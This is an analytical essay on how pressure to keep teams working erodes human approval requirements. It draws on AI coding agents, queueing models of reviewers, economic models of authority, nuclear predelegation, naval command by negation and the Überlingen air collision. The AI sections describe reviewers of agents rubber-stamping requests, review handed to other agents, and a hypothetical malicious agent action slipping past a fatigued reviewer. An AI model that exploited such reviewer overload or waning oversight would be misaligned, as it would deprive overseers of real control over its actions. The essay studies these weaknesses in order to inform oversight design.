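# How pressure to keep a team coordinated erodes human approval requirements

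## Approval requirements and the cost of waiting for them

An approval requirement is a rule that a named person must approve an action before a person or machine takes it. Armed forces require approval for the release of weapons, banks for large payments, and software companies for changes to code their customers rely on. The rule adds a second judgement before an action has consequences. It also makes people wait, which is more disruptive when colleagues or other machines cannot continue their work until the answer comes. Organisations in that position often weaken the rule. Some do so openly, by changing who decides. In others, the approver keeps signing requests but no longer reads them.

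A small software team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached this position within five months. From late August 2025, its engineers had Codex, the company's AI agent for programming, write all the code for a product. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.) Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in that time. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and in most companies a colleague has to approve it before it is merged. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and produced about a million lines of code in total, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 new lines a day to review everything.

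People's capacity to check the work became the bottleneck. The team gave Codex the means to launch the application, operate it and read its logs, and then passed nearly all review to other agents. People may still review a pull request, but they don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where output is low. Corrections still took time, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until it gave that job to agents as well. The product gained hundreds of users inside the company. Lopopolo leaves open how such a codebase holds together over years, and the account comes from the company that sells the agent.

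Anthropic, a rival AI company, has measured the same shortage across its staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour of human work, and that human attention had become the limit on output. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read all of it. Accounts of the study differ on what its most quoted number, 80%, measures. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, says that 80% of a session's time is spent waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, says that such waiting accounts for 80% of session delays, which is a much weaker claim. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, adds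 that a measure based on clock time counts an employee who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business; an idle agent does little harm unless somebody needs its output.

### What an approval requirement is, and what presses on it

Many arrangements that pass for approval do not meet the definition. In *Azure Human Approvals*, a guide for people who build agents on Microsoft's cloud service, Bertram (2026) describes three teams that would each report having human approval. The first posts a card in a chat channel, but nothing in the workflow waits for the reply. The second has a yes-or-no field in the request, but the requesting program fills it in. In the third team's workflow, the run stops before the agent's tool executes and resumes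 only when an identified person decides. Only the third team has an approval requirement. Such a requirement always involves waiting, because an action that can go ahead before the answer arrives does not depend on the answer.

A hard block stops a person from taking an action and gives them no way to override it. A soft block is a warning that the person can click past. An approval requirement works as a hard block until the approver says yes.

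An approver can face three kinds of pressure, which are easily confused. Time pressure comes from a deadline, as when a payment must be sent before the bank closes. Volume pressure comes from too many requests for one person's attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents, warns that review gets worse as requests become too frequent or too hurried. Coordination pressure arises because other team members depend on an action, and it pushes people to act without waiting.

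Coordination pressure can be strong even with no deadline and very few requests. Suppose an engineer wants to rename a field in a shared database. The change has no deadline and is the only request that day, but eight colleagues have written code that uses the new name and can't test it until the change goes in. A quicker answer would help them, as would arranging the work so that fewer people depend on that answer. Adding approvers would help little if someone is already considering the request and needs an hour to think. Teams of AI agents have the same structure. An orchestrator agent divides a task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. If one sub-agent stops to wait for a person, the orchestrator may be unable to assemble the whole, and the other sub-agents may run out of things to do.

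### Four ways an approval weakens

Organisations relieve these pressures in four ways, and the effects on the human decision are quite different.

Delegation in advance means approving a class of actions beforehand, within stated limits. In nuclear command, this is called predelegation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends something similar for AI agents, in which an automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions while a person still reviews irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. A classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked, often applies the limits. A person has still approved the category of actions, but hasn't seen the specific action being taken.

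Under veto control, an action goes ahead unless a person stops it. The US Navy calls its version command by negation. If that person is asleep, distracted or out of contact, the action goes ahead, whereas an approval requirement would hold it back.

A nominal approval is one that a person gives without examining the thing approved. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical automatic guards on an AI agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The reviewer with five requests reads each one, but the reviewer with five hundred starts clicking by habit around the three-hundredth harmless request and approves a malicious action that comes later. The cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. Researchers have tried to measure it among users of coding agents. The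 paper's results come from modelling, not from observing people at work.

A decision is made upstream when earlier steps have settled it and it is no longer practical for the final approver to change it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) mentions company directors who first get involved when they receive the annual report, and outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished. Both usually have to accept what they receive, however carefully they read it.

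Delegation in advance and veto control change the written rule, which gives people a text they can date, dispute and repeal. Nominal approval and decisions made upstream leave the rule unchanged, and an auditor who counts signatures will find all of them. Neely argues that in AI governance, a control that depends on sustained attention can decay without leaving any trace in a compliance report.

### What a queue does to a reviewer

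Simple arithmetic shows how quickly waiting becomes a serious cost. Take one reviewer who can complete *m* reviews an hour, with *r* requests an hour arriving at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from sending a request to getting an answer, including the review, is

W = 1 / (m − r).

The formula assumes that review times vary at random around their mean, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the version for several reviewers to work out how many people an oversight scheme needs. With reviews of 50 seconds on average, *m* is 72. Let each agent send six requests an hour:

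| Agents | Requests per hour | Mean time with 50-second reviews | Mean time with 25-second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 1 min 40 s | 33 s |
| 8 | 48 | 2 min 30 s | 38 s |
| 10 | 60 | 5 min | 43 s |
| 11 | 66 | 10 min | 46 s |
| 12 | 72 | grows without limit | 50 s |

Going from ten agents to eleven adds a tenth to the reviewer's work but doubles the wait for approval. With twelve agents, requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can answer them, and the queue never reaches a stable length.

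The last column shows why a reviewer might be tempted to rush. A second reviewer who also takes 50 seconds per request would bring the figure for ten agents down to about a minute, but would cost a salary. Halving the time spent on each request brings it down to 43 seconds, without any harm that anyone will notice that day. Rushing is the easiest way to reduce the delay, and the reviewer can do it without asking anybody.

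Careful reading also delays other people. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models human review of AI-assisted work, notes that time spent on one draft is taken from everything else in the line, so scrutinising a single item causes more total delay when the line is congested. Occasional long reviews make the waits much longer, even if the average review time stays the same. With the same ten agents and 50-second average, if 95% of reviews take 20 seconds and the other 5% take a little over ten minutes, the mean wait before a review begins rises from about four minutes to sixteen. A reviewer who approves routine requests quickly and stops to think about the odd ones is doing what a good reviewer should do, but this makes everyone behind an odd request wait longer.

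The simple formula overstates the problem in one respect. An agent that is waiting sends no further requests, so the line cannot grow forever. If each agent works for ten minutes on average between requests, ten agents wait about two minutes each time and together make 50 requests an hour instead of 60. Twenty agents wait nearly seven minutes and make 71 requests an hour instead of 120. The reviewer can approve at most 72 actions an hour however many agents the team runs, so adding agents beyond twenty mostly adds waiting. A manager who has paid for those agents then sees the reviewer as the reason they are idle.

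Genuine remedies all have visible drawbacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. Beyond it, the system must slow down, pause the agents with the least important work, or add reviewers. *SARC* ties staffing to the rule for human review, because a stricter rule sends more requests to the same people. It also sets a limit that is especially relevant to veto control. If the mean wait is longer than the period in which someone could still easily undo the action, referring it to a person comes too late to be useful.

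### What interdependence adds

When a team's work needs every member at once, one member waiting for an approval stops everyone. If each member is waiting 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is waiting is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. For a team of twenty, it is 64%. An approval process that seems tolerable to each member can therefore stop the whole team for most of the day. For a team of twenty to keep working 90% of the time, each member could be waiting only about 0.5% of the time.

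In real teams, few tasks need everyone at every moment, so one blockage seldom stops all work. Members who share an approver also tend to get stuck together, so stoppages happen on fewer days but are worse. A wait still uses more working time when more people depend on the answer. Five minutes of waiting uses five minutes of work if nobody else is waiting on the answer, and nearly an hour if ten members stand idle for it. The chance that the action is a bad one, and the damage it would do, stay the same. Coordination pressure therefore makes a given check seem less worthwhile as the team grows, even where the check is just as useful.

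### Formal and real authority

A superior who lets requests through unread still has the right to refuse them. Aghion and Tirole, two economists, built a model of that gap. They call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. In the model a subordinate looks for a promising project and proposes it. The superior may investigate too. If she discovers what each project is worth, she picks the one she likes best. If she does not, she accepts his proposal, since picking for herself in ignorance would probably turn out worse. Her expected benefit is

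u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E).

Here *E* is the probability that she learns what the projects are worth, and *e* is the same probability for him. *B* is the value to her of the best project. The factor α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. She can expect α·*B* when he picks his own favourite. The last term, g_P(E), is the burden on her of finding out what the projects are worth. So *E*·*B* covers the cases in which she decides, and (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* covers those in which he decides and she signs.

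Let *e* be 0.8 and α be 0.9. A superior who fully understands nine proposals in ten leaves the decision to her subordinate 8% of the time and can expect 97% of *B*, before counting her own effort. If overload lowers *E* to one in ten, her subordinate in effect decides 72% of the time and she can expect only 75% of *B*, even though her job description hasn't changed.

Her effort *E* satisfies (1 − αe)·B = g_P′(E), so she investigates until the gain from a little more certainty no longer outweighs the extra effort. She gains less from investigating as *e* and α rise, so she sensibly gives less scrutiny to a capable subordinate whose aims match hers. When she has several subordinates, attention to one makes attention to the others harder, and *E* falls for each. Aghion and Tirole treat speed in a separate version, where each day of investigation loses a day's profit. The shorter the product's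 commercial life, the sooner she gives up and signs, and if α is high enough she signs without looking at all. They do not model a team that waits for her answer, but the team's lost time could be added to the loss from each day's delay.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with some overload, because a subordinate works harder at finding good projects when he expects his superior to leave him alone, and a busy superior cannot meddle even if she would like to. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, that closely resembles veto control. The subordinate starts without asking, and the superior can stop him later at a cost. She does so only when the loss she would avoid is larger than that cost, so she lets small mistakes go. This works only while stopping is possible, because the cost of reversing an action that nobody can take back is in effect unlimited.

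Another assumption in the model is that an unread proposal is, on average, worth having, which is why the superior signs without reading. Aghion and Tirole note that if some of the subordinate's likely projects would harm the superior, she should sign only after seeing information that rules those out. Many approval requirements exist because an action could be dangerous, and approving such an action without reading the proposal is much harder to defend as a way to save effort.

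### Coordination as a reason for central authority

The need to work together, treated so far as a reason to do without the approver, is also one of the oldest reasons for having one. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that a large company without a managerial hierarchy is little more than a federation of autonomous offices and cannot coordinate its own operations. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) cites the US congressman Jim Ramstad, who called for a single director over the intelligence agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because their operations needed better coordination. An approver who sees every request can notice when two of them conflict, while team members who act separately within their own permissions may find out only afterwards.

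Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, took the other side. In 1923 Sloan set up a committee in which engineers from the different divisions exchanged information, and left the division managers in full control of their own operations. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, set out to establish when Chandler is right and when Sloan is. Their company has two divisions, and the first division's profit is

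π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)².

The division can earn at most *K*₁. It earns less when its decision *d*₁ departs from local conditions θ₁ or from the other division's decision *d*₂, and δ measures how much coordination matters. Each manager knows only one division's local conditions. Headquarters knows neither division's and has to rely on what the managers tell it, which it cannot check. λ measures how partisan the managers are. At ½ they care equally about both divisions, and at 1 they care only about their own.

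Even a large δ does not ensure that headquarters makes better decisions than the managers, because their reports to headquarters become less informative as coordination becomes more important. Headquarters gives less weight to local conditions and imposes a compromise, and the managers foresee this and exaggerate. When managers deal directly with each other, a greater need for coordination gives each more reason to heed the other, so each gains less by exaggerating. Alonso and colleagues prove that if λ is above ½ but no more than 17/28 (about 0.61), leaving decisions with the managers gives better results however much coordination matters. If coordination matters little, leaving decisions with the managers is better at any level of partisanship. Headquarters does better only when managers are strongly partisan and the need for coordination is large. Aghion and Tirole reach a related result: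 a subordinate whose aims differ from his superior's may withhold information for fear that she will use it to overrule him.

Applied to approval requirements, the argument favours a central approver when members pursue separate goals and their actions must fit closely together, and direct communication when they share a goal. But headquarters in the model answers at once and makes the decisions itself, whereas an approver only accepts or refuses them. If members had to wait for headquarters in the queue described above, the case for leaving decisions with them would be stronger. However, every loss in the model is a matter of degree, either a product that suits its market a little less well or a part that fits a little worse. A finding about average profits therefore cannot settle whether a team should do without an approver whose task is to prevent one irreversible mistake.

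## Nuclear and naval command from the 1950s to the 1980s

The approval requirement for American nuclear weapons began with a handwritten note. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, learned from a memorandum that a third bomb would soon be ready. He wrote on it that nobody was to drop the bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) shows that President Truman had left the timing of the first two bombs largely to the military. Truman now kept the decision himself, and later said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The National Security Council made this formal policy in 1948. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the bombs, so the armed forces had to ask for them before using them.

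Waiting for approval did little harm while no other country had nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in 1953, and American planners began to fear a surprise attack. A practice alert in June 1955 showed how slow the procedures were. The Department of Defense (1956) warned President Eisenhower in a letter that authority to move weapons out of civilian custody might be seriously delayed, even if no attack disrupted the work of the officials responsible.

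### Authority in advance

A rule that only the president may approve the use of nuclear weapons works only if the president is alive and can be reached. A Soviet first strike on Washington could have left commanders waiting for an answer that never came while their forces were destroyed. If the Soviets knew this, they would have had good reason to strike Washington first. In February 1956 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. The pressure in this case came more from lack of time than from the need to coordinate, although an entire force depended on one person's answer.

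Feaver and Geers compare predelegation with the alternatives in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. The legal line of succession runs through officials who mostly knew little about nuclear war plans, and many of them might have died in the same attack that killed the president. If command passed automatically down the military chain, several people could each believe they were in charge as communications failed and came back. Communications that could survive any attack would have been ruinously expensive. Predelegation cost almost nothing, and the president could set its limits beforehand and take back command once contact returned.

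Eisenhower began in April 1956 by giving permission to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking the United States. Even this narrow permission covered many weapons. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, according to the National Security Archive (2010), a research institute that obtains and publishes secret government records. Eisenhower approved a wider authorisation in May 1957 and detailed instructions for commanders in 1959.

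How much a commander could do alone depended on the kind of attack. According to the National Security Archive's account of a 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, senior commanders could fire without consulting anyone at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles at the United States. If Soviet forces attacked American forces abroad, the commander first had to try to reach the president by every means that did not endanger the command itself. If that failed, he could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against Soviet territory. Strategic Air Command could strike the Soviet Union itself only if Soviet strategic forces had attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president.

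Orders to individual commands added conditions. The permission in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or a successor. The companion order, the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required that command to identify every possible means of communication beforehand. Its commander could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. The order also required him to warn bomber crews that they might be called back before reaching their targets, which left room for a veto after take-off.

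The limits were hard to write. In 1958 James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, reviewed a draft in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. He noted that it defined an attack as a major assault threatening the country or its main forces, yet gave as an example a single submarine trying to enter a major harbour submerged. The draft let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might instead be from a Middle Eastern country. It also allowed fire at attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, which with long-range weapons could amount to retaliation. The final instructions also had a large gap. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) points out that for American forces overseas they mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional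 ones. Commanders could therefore have used nuclear weapons without a president's order if a Soviet army had overrun West Germany with tanks.

Eisenhower relied on the discipline of a few people. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he did not want them to pass the authority down without his approval. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific at the time, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt gave similar authority to his own subordinates anyway. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and his subordinates regularly lost contact with Hawaii, so the reasoning used to justify delegating authority to him applied equally to them. Not every commander shared the president's caution. Feaver and Geers quote General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command telling a presidential commission in 1957 that if he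 saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. He would have been striking before the Russians did anything the instructions defined as an attack.

### Revision in secret

In January 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy that, under existing instructions, a subordinate who could not reach him might start a thermonuclear war in response to a substantial Russian military action. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Seven years later the standing orders, code-named Furtherance, still called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that this applied no matter which country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson's advisers unanimously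 recommended a change, and in October 1968 he approved one that kept the advance authority but made it much less dangerous. Commanders could now limit their response and direct it at the country responsible, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

People can dispute a written delegation only if they can read it. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. The historian David Rosenberg mentioned it in print in 1983, and the first documents appeared in March 1998 with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The government declassified Eisenhower's instructions on 4 April 2001 but still withheld some passages.

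Accounts conflict on whether the United States later ended predelegation. Knight-Boyle concludes that it eventually did, and dates the end of the last formal authority, which covered the air defence of North America, to 1992. But *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited sources who said that some elements survived, and Burr, like Feaver and Geers, holds that the public record does not settle the matter. The present American commitment to keep a human in every decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't settle it either, because that human could be a general rather than the president. No commander ever used the authority, but the emergencies it was meant for never came, so its safety remains untested.

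### Coded locks

While these instructions were in force, the government was also making approval harder to bypass. A written rule does little to stop someone who has a working weapon and decides to ignore the rule. The United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worried that front-line commanders might fire these weapons on their own initiative if a stronger conventional force overran their positions.

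A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. A crew can guard, move and load the weapon without the code, but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. A higher headquarters keeps the code and releases it with the order to fire, so the lock physically enforces the requirement for approval. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

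Kennedy ordered these locks in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. A paper filed with *NSAM 160* lists what a lock might achieve, from the least to the most technically difficult: stop a single psychotic person, satisfy the legal and political demand for American control, or prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat. The last aim is the hardest because those troops have time, tools and a strong motive.

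The Joint Chiefs resisted permissive action links. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, they put readiness first, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. If the code arrived late, a crew would be unable to use a locked weapon when they needed it. According to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, the prototype was called a "proscribed action link" until military leaders objected that the name suggested a prohibition. Other accounts give the original word as "prescribed".

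The objections did not stop the programme in Europe, which the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave top national priority. Elsewhere the locks came more slowly. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on locks for the new intercontinental missiles until a feasibility study was ready. Missile submarines, which are especially hard to reach by radio, could launch without an outside code until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle.

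Locks and predelegation conflict. A commander who has advance authority but no code cannot use that authority when communications fail, which is when he is meant to use it. If he has the code, the lock restrains only the people below him. Feaver and Geers add that such a commander must be able to issue an order that looks legitimate to everyone further down, even when it isn't. The lock therefore requires approval from whoever holds the code, who may not be the president.

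The approval requirement grew stronger in these years even though missiles were cutting warning times to half an hour or less. According to Knight-Boyle, authority returned to the president partly because of a growing recognition of the risks, and partly because of early warning, better communications and forces that could respond faster. These improvements made waiting less dangerous, so presidents could be sure of retaliating without giving up as much control.

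### Composite warfare and command by negation

Better communications made it easier for a president to take one rare decision, but they made work harder for an admiral at sea, who had to take many decisions at once. In the US Navy, the officer in tactical command had traditionally directed the ships of a force from the centre. By the 1970s, radar aircraft, listening devices on the seabed and satellites were reporting far more ships, submarines and aircraft over a much larger area than before. Each report could require a decision, and a decision about one ship often affected others, because they shared aircraft and covered each other's gaps. The new equipment increased the admiral's work much faster than his capacity to do it. It also gave subordinates enough of the overall picture to act sensibly on their own.

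Captain P. J. Doerr argued for delegation in the U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986). In a war with the Soviet Union, one force might have to control most of the Norwegian Sea, and fast weapons would leave only tens of minutes for a decision. Doerr thought that no "single brain", however good its staff and computers, could keep detailed control of such a battle. Under the composite warfare doctrine, which Captain Stuart Landersman devised in the late 1970s, an overall commander delegated the fight against aircraft, ships and submarines to separate subordinate commanders. According to CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, the doctrine was meant to create a command structure that could react quickly and survive losses.

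Admirals had already given up much of the real authority over these decisions before the new doctrine. After Vietnam, Doerr writes, battle group commanders concentrated on attacking targets ashore and informally left the fight against ships and submarines to the carrier, where junior officers kept track of the situation with little guidance from anyone senior. The doctrine gave this authority to experienced officers and made them formally responsible for it.

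These officers worked under command by negation, the Navy's form of veto control. A subordinate reports what he intends to do "unless otherwise directed", does it, and keeps reporting. U.S. Navy doctrine defines command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action. By these definitions, the admiral delegates much of the command but keeps control.

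Suppose a bomber approaches a carrier in wartime at ten nautical miles a minute and can launch its missiles from 80 miles away. Identifying it takes two minutes, and fighters already in the air need four more to get into position. A message takes a minute to reach the admiral, who must first spend two minutes on each of two other matters and then needs a minute for this one.

| Minute | Ask and wait | Report and act |
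|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cruiser detects the bomber 180 miles from the carrier | The same |
| 2 | The cruiser identifies it and asks permission to send fighters | The air-defence commander on the cruiser sends fighters and reports the intention |
| 3 | The request joins the admiral's queue | The report joins the admiral's queue |
| 6 | The cruiser is still waiting | The fighters fire, with the bomber 120 miles away |
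| 8 | The admiral approves | The admiral finishes reading the report |
| 10 | The bomber launches its missiles | |
| 12 | The fighters are in position | |

If the admiral is free, both systems work. Permission comes at minute four and the fighters fire at minute eight, two minutes before the bomber can launch. Under command by negation an objection also comes at minute four, two minutes before the fighters fire. With two matters ahead in the queue, the approval comes too late to stop the bomber, and an objection would come too late to save a friendly aircraft that the cruiser had misidentified. An overloaded superior is no better at vetoing than at approving. The doctrine helps because other commanders take over some of the queue and because the admiral can skip routine reports, but mainly because it changes what happens when no answer comes. (In the automatic mode of Patriot, an Army air-defence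 missile system, the time for an objection later shrank to seconds.)

### Faults of the doctrine

Treating silence as approval makes sense in open war, when an enemy who gets through may sink the carrier. In a crisis short of war, a mistaken shot may be the greater danger. A destroyer captain who finds a foreign submarine within torpedo range of the carrier has a sound tactical reason to attack it, but may not know that the two governments are close to a settlement. The admiral might know, but under command by negation must notice the captain's report and object in time to stop the attack. Doerr conceded that limited wars would require major changes to the doctrine, and noted that it allowed the overall commander to keep control of some functions.

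The veto also depends on working communications. Doerr expected fleets to restrict their radio and radar emissions at the start of a campaign to avoid detection, and subordinates to carry out responses planned beforehand. If subordinates cannot report their actions, their superior has nothing to object to, and command by negation amounts to delegating decisions in advance.

Dividing a force by type of warfare created new disputes between its parts, because most ships can do several jobs. In a piece published alongside Doerr's, Commander George Galdorisi imagined a planning conference at which the antisubmarine and antisurface commanders argue over who will "own" the same destroyers. Doerr believed commanders could manage this by giving each ship one main task. The Marine Corps Association's *MAGTF Warlords* argues that in Grenada and Beirut the arrangement also shifted authority from the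 amphibious force commander to the composite warfare commander operating alongside. Many officers thought the whole scheme excessive for a group as small as one carrier and five escorts.

Doerr judged that Pacific Fleet exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985 had validated the doctrine, as far as the reports could show, but acknowledged that the Navy had rarely tried it in realistic conditions.

Superiors could also undo the delegation without repealing it. An admiral who receives reports so that he can veto bad decisions is also tempted to improve adequate ones, and more so as communications improve. Critics of the doctrine claimed that command by exception discouraged initiative. Doerr rejected this, arguing that the procedures left much of the execution to individual ships, but that is true only while the admiral refrains from meddling. A captain who has had several orders reversed may well start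 waiting for a sign of approval before acting, which brings back the delays the doctrine was meant to remove.

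## Aircraft collision avoidance and Patriot air defence, 1980s to 2000s

An airline pilot who wants to change altitude in controlled airspace must first get clearance from an air traffic controller. This approval is required because the controller can see all the traffic in the area, while each crew sees very little of it. An important exception applies when the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer carried by most airliners, predicts a collision within about half a minute and orders the crew to climb or descend. Crews follow the order without asking for clearance, and since 2003 international rules have required them to follow it even if the controller has told them to do the opposite.

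The US Army made a similar exception for Patriot, its main air-defence missile system, which has a mode in which it fires without waiting for an operator's consent. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

### How TCAS pairs its orders

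The United States made TCAS compulsory on aircraft with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, after a series of accidents and near misses. Europe followed in 2000. The system needs no equipment on the ground. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies when a radar interrogates it, and TCAS sends out interrogations of its own. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, a directional antenna gives its bearing, and the reply itself contains its altitude. From successive replies the computer works out how fast the two aircraft are closing, and so how long they have until they are nearest each other:

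time left = distance / closing speed.

At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the crew starts looking for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, if the two are still going to pass too close, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order to climb or descend.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange their choices by data link, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The logic avoids making the flight paths cross, so the lower aircraft descends, even if it is only 50 feet lower. Each crew should react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If both crews do this and keep going until the aircraft pass, the aircraft will be roughly 1,400 feet apart.

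A crew that ignores a TCAS order loses its own protection and leaves the other aircraft less well protected than if the crew's aircraft had carried no TCAS at all, according to training guidance in ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the United Nations aviation agency to its member states. The other aircraft's computer can choose either direction when it meets an aircraft without TCAS, but when both aircraft have TCAS, it must keep to the direction coordinated with the first aircraft's order.

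TCAS can reverse both orders if a crew goes the wrong way, but only under narrow conditions. At least nine seconds must have passed since the first order, and at least four must remain. The aircraft must also already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, which never happens when two aircraft descend side by side at the same rate. These conditions stop the orders from switching back and forth, which would soon make pilots distrust the system.

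### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, Germany. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, 69 of them in the Tupolev. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for that part of German airspace. According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, one controller was doing the work of several people because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode that lacked the visual conflict alert, and had switched off the main telephone system. The backup telephone was faulty.

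The Boeing levelled off at 36,000 feet at 21:29:50 UTC, about 23:30 local time. The Tupolev's crew called Zurich 21 seconds later and reported the same altitude. The aircraft were then 64 nautical miles apart on paths that crossed at right angles, and the controller did not notice the conflict. A delayed Airbus was approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport, and the controller spent much of the next few minutes at a second desk, trying to telephone the airport about it.

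At 21:33:18 the Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing on their TCAS display, 27 miles away. Six seconds later an alarm warned a controller in Karlsruhe, who tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The Karlsruhe controllers could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but they were not allowed to act outside their own area without first consulting the responsible controller in Zurich. The BFU thought they were right not to broadcast, because a warning would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision. 21:33:49 was the last moment when a normal descent could have kept the aircraft properly separated.

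In the Tupolev, an instructor in the right-hand seat was in command and another pilot was flying. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic, 9.9 nautical miles away | The same warning; the copilot has just left his seat | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
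| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain begins one | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the order to climb; the instructor answers, "He is guiding us down" | | |
| 21:35:03 | The crew acknowledges and keeps descending | | Repeats the instruction, then places the Boeing on the wrong side |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
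| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot speaks up again | | The radar screen first shows the Boeing descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

TCAS worked as its designers intended in both aircraft. The two were descending at almost the same rate, with less than 100 feet between them, so it did not reverse its orders. The Boeing's crew narrowed the gap by descending faster, as ordered.

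The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would have avoided the collision. The controller's instruction would probably also have prevented it if neither crew had followed TCAS. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude at impact, so it would have passed safely beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

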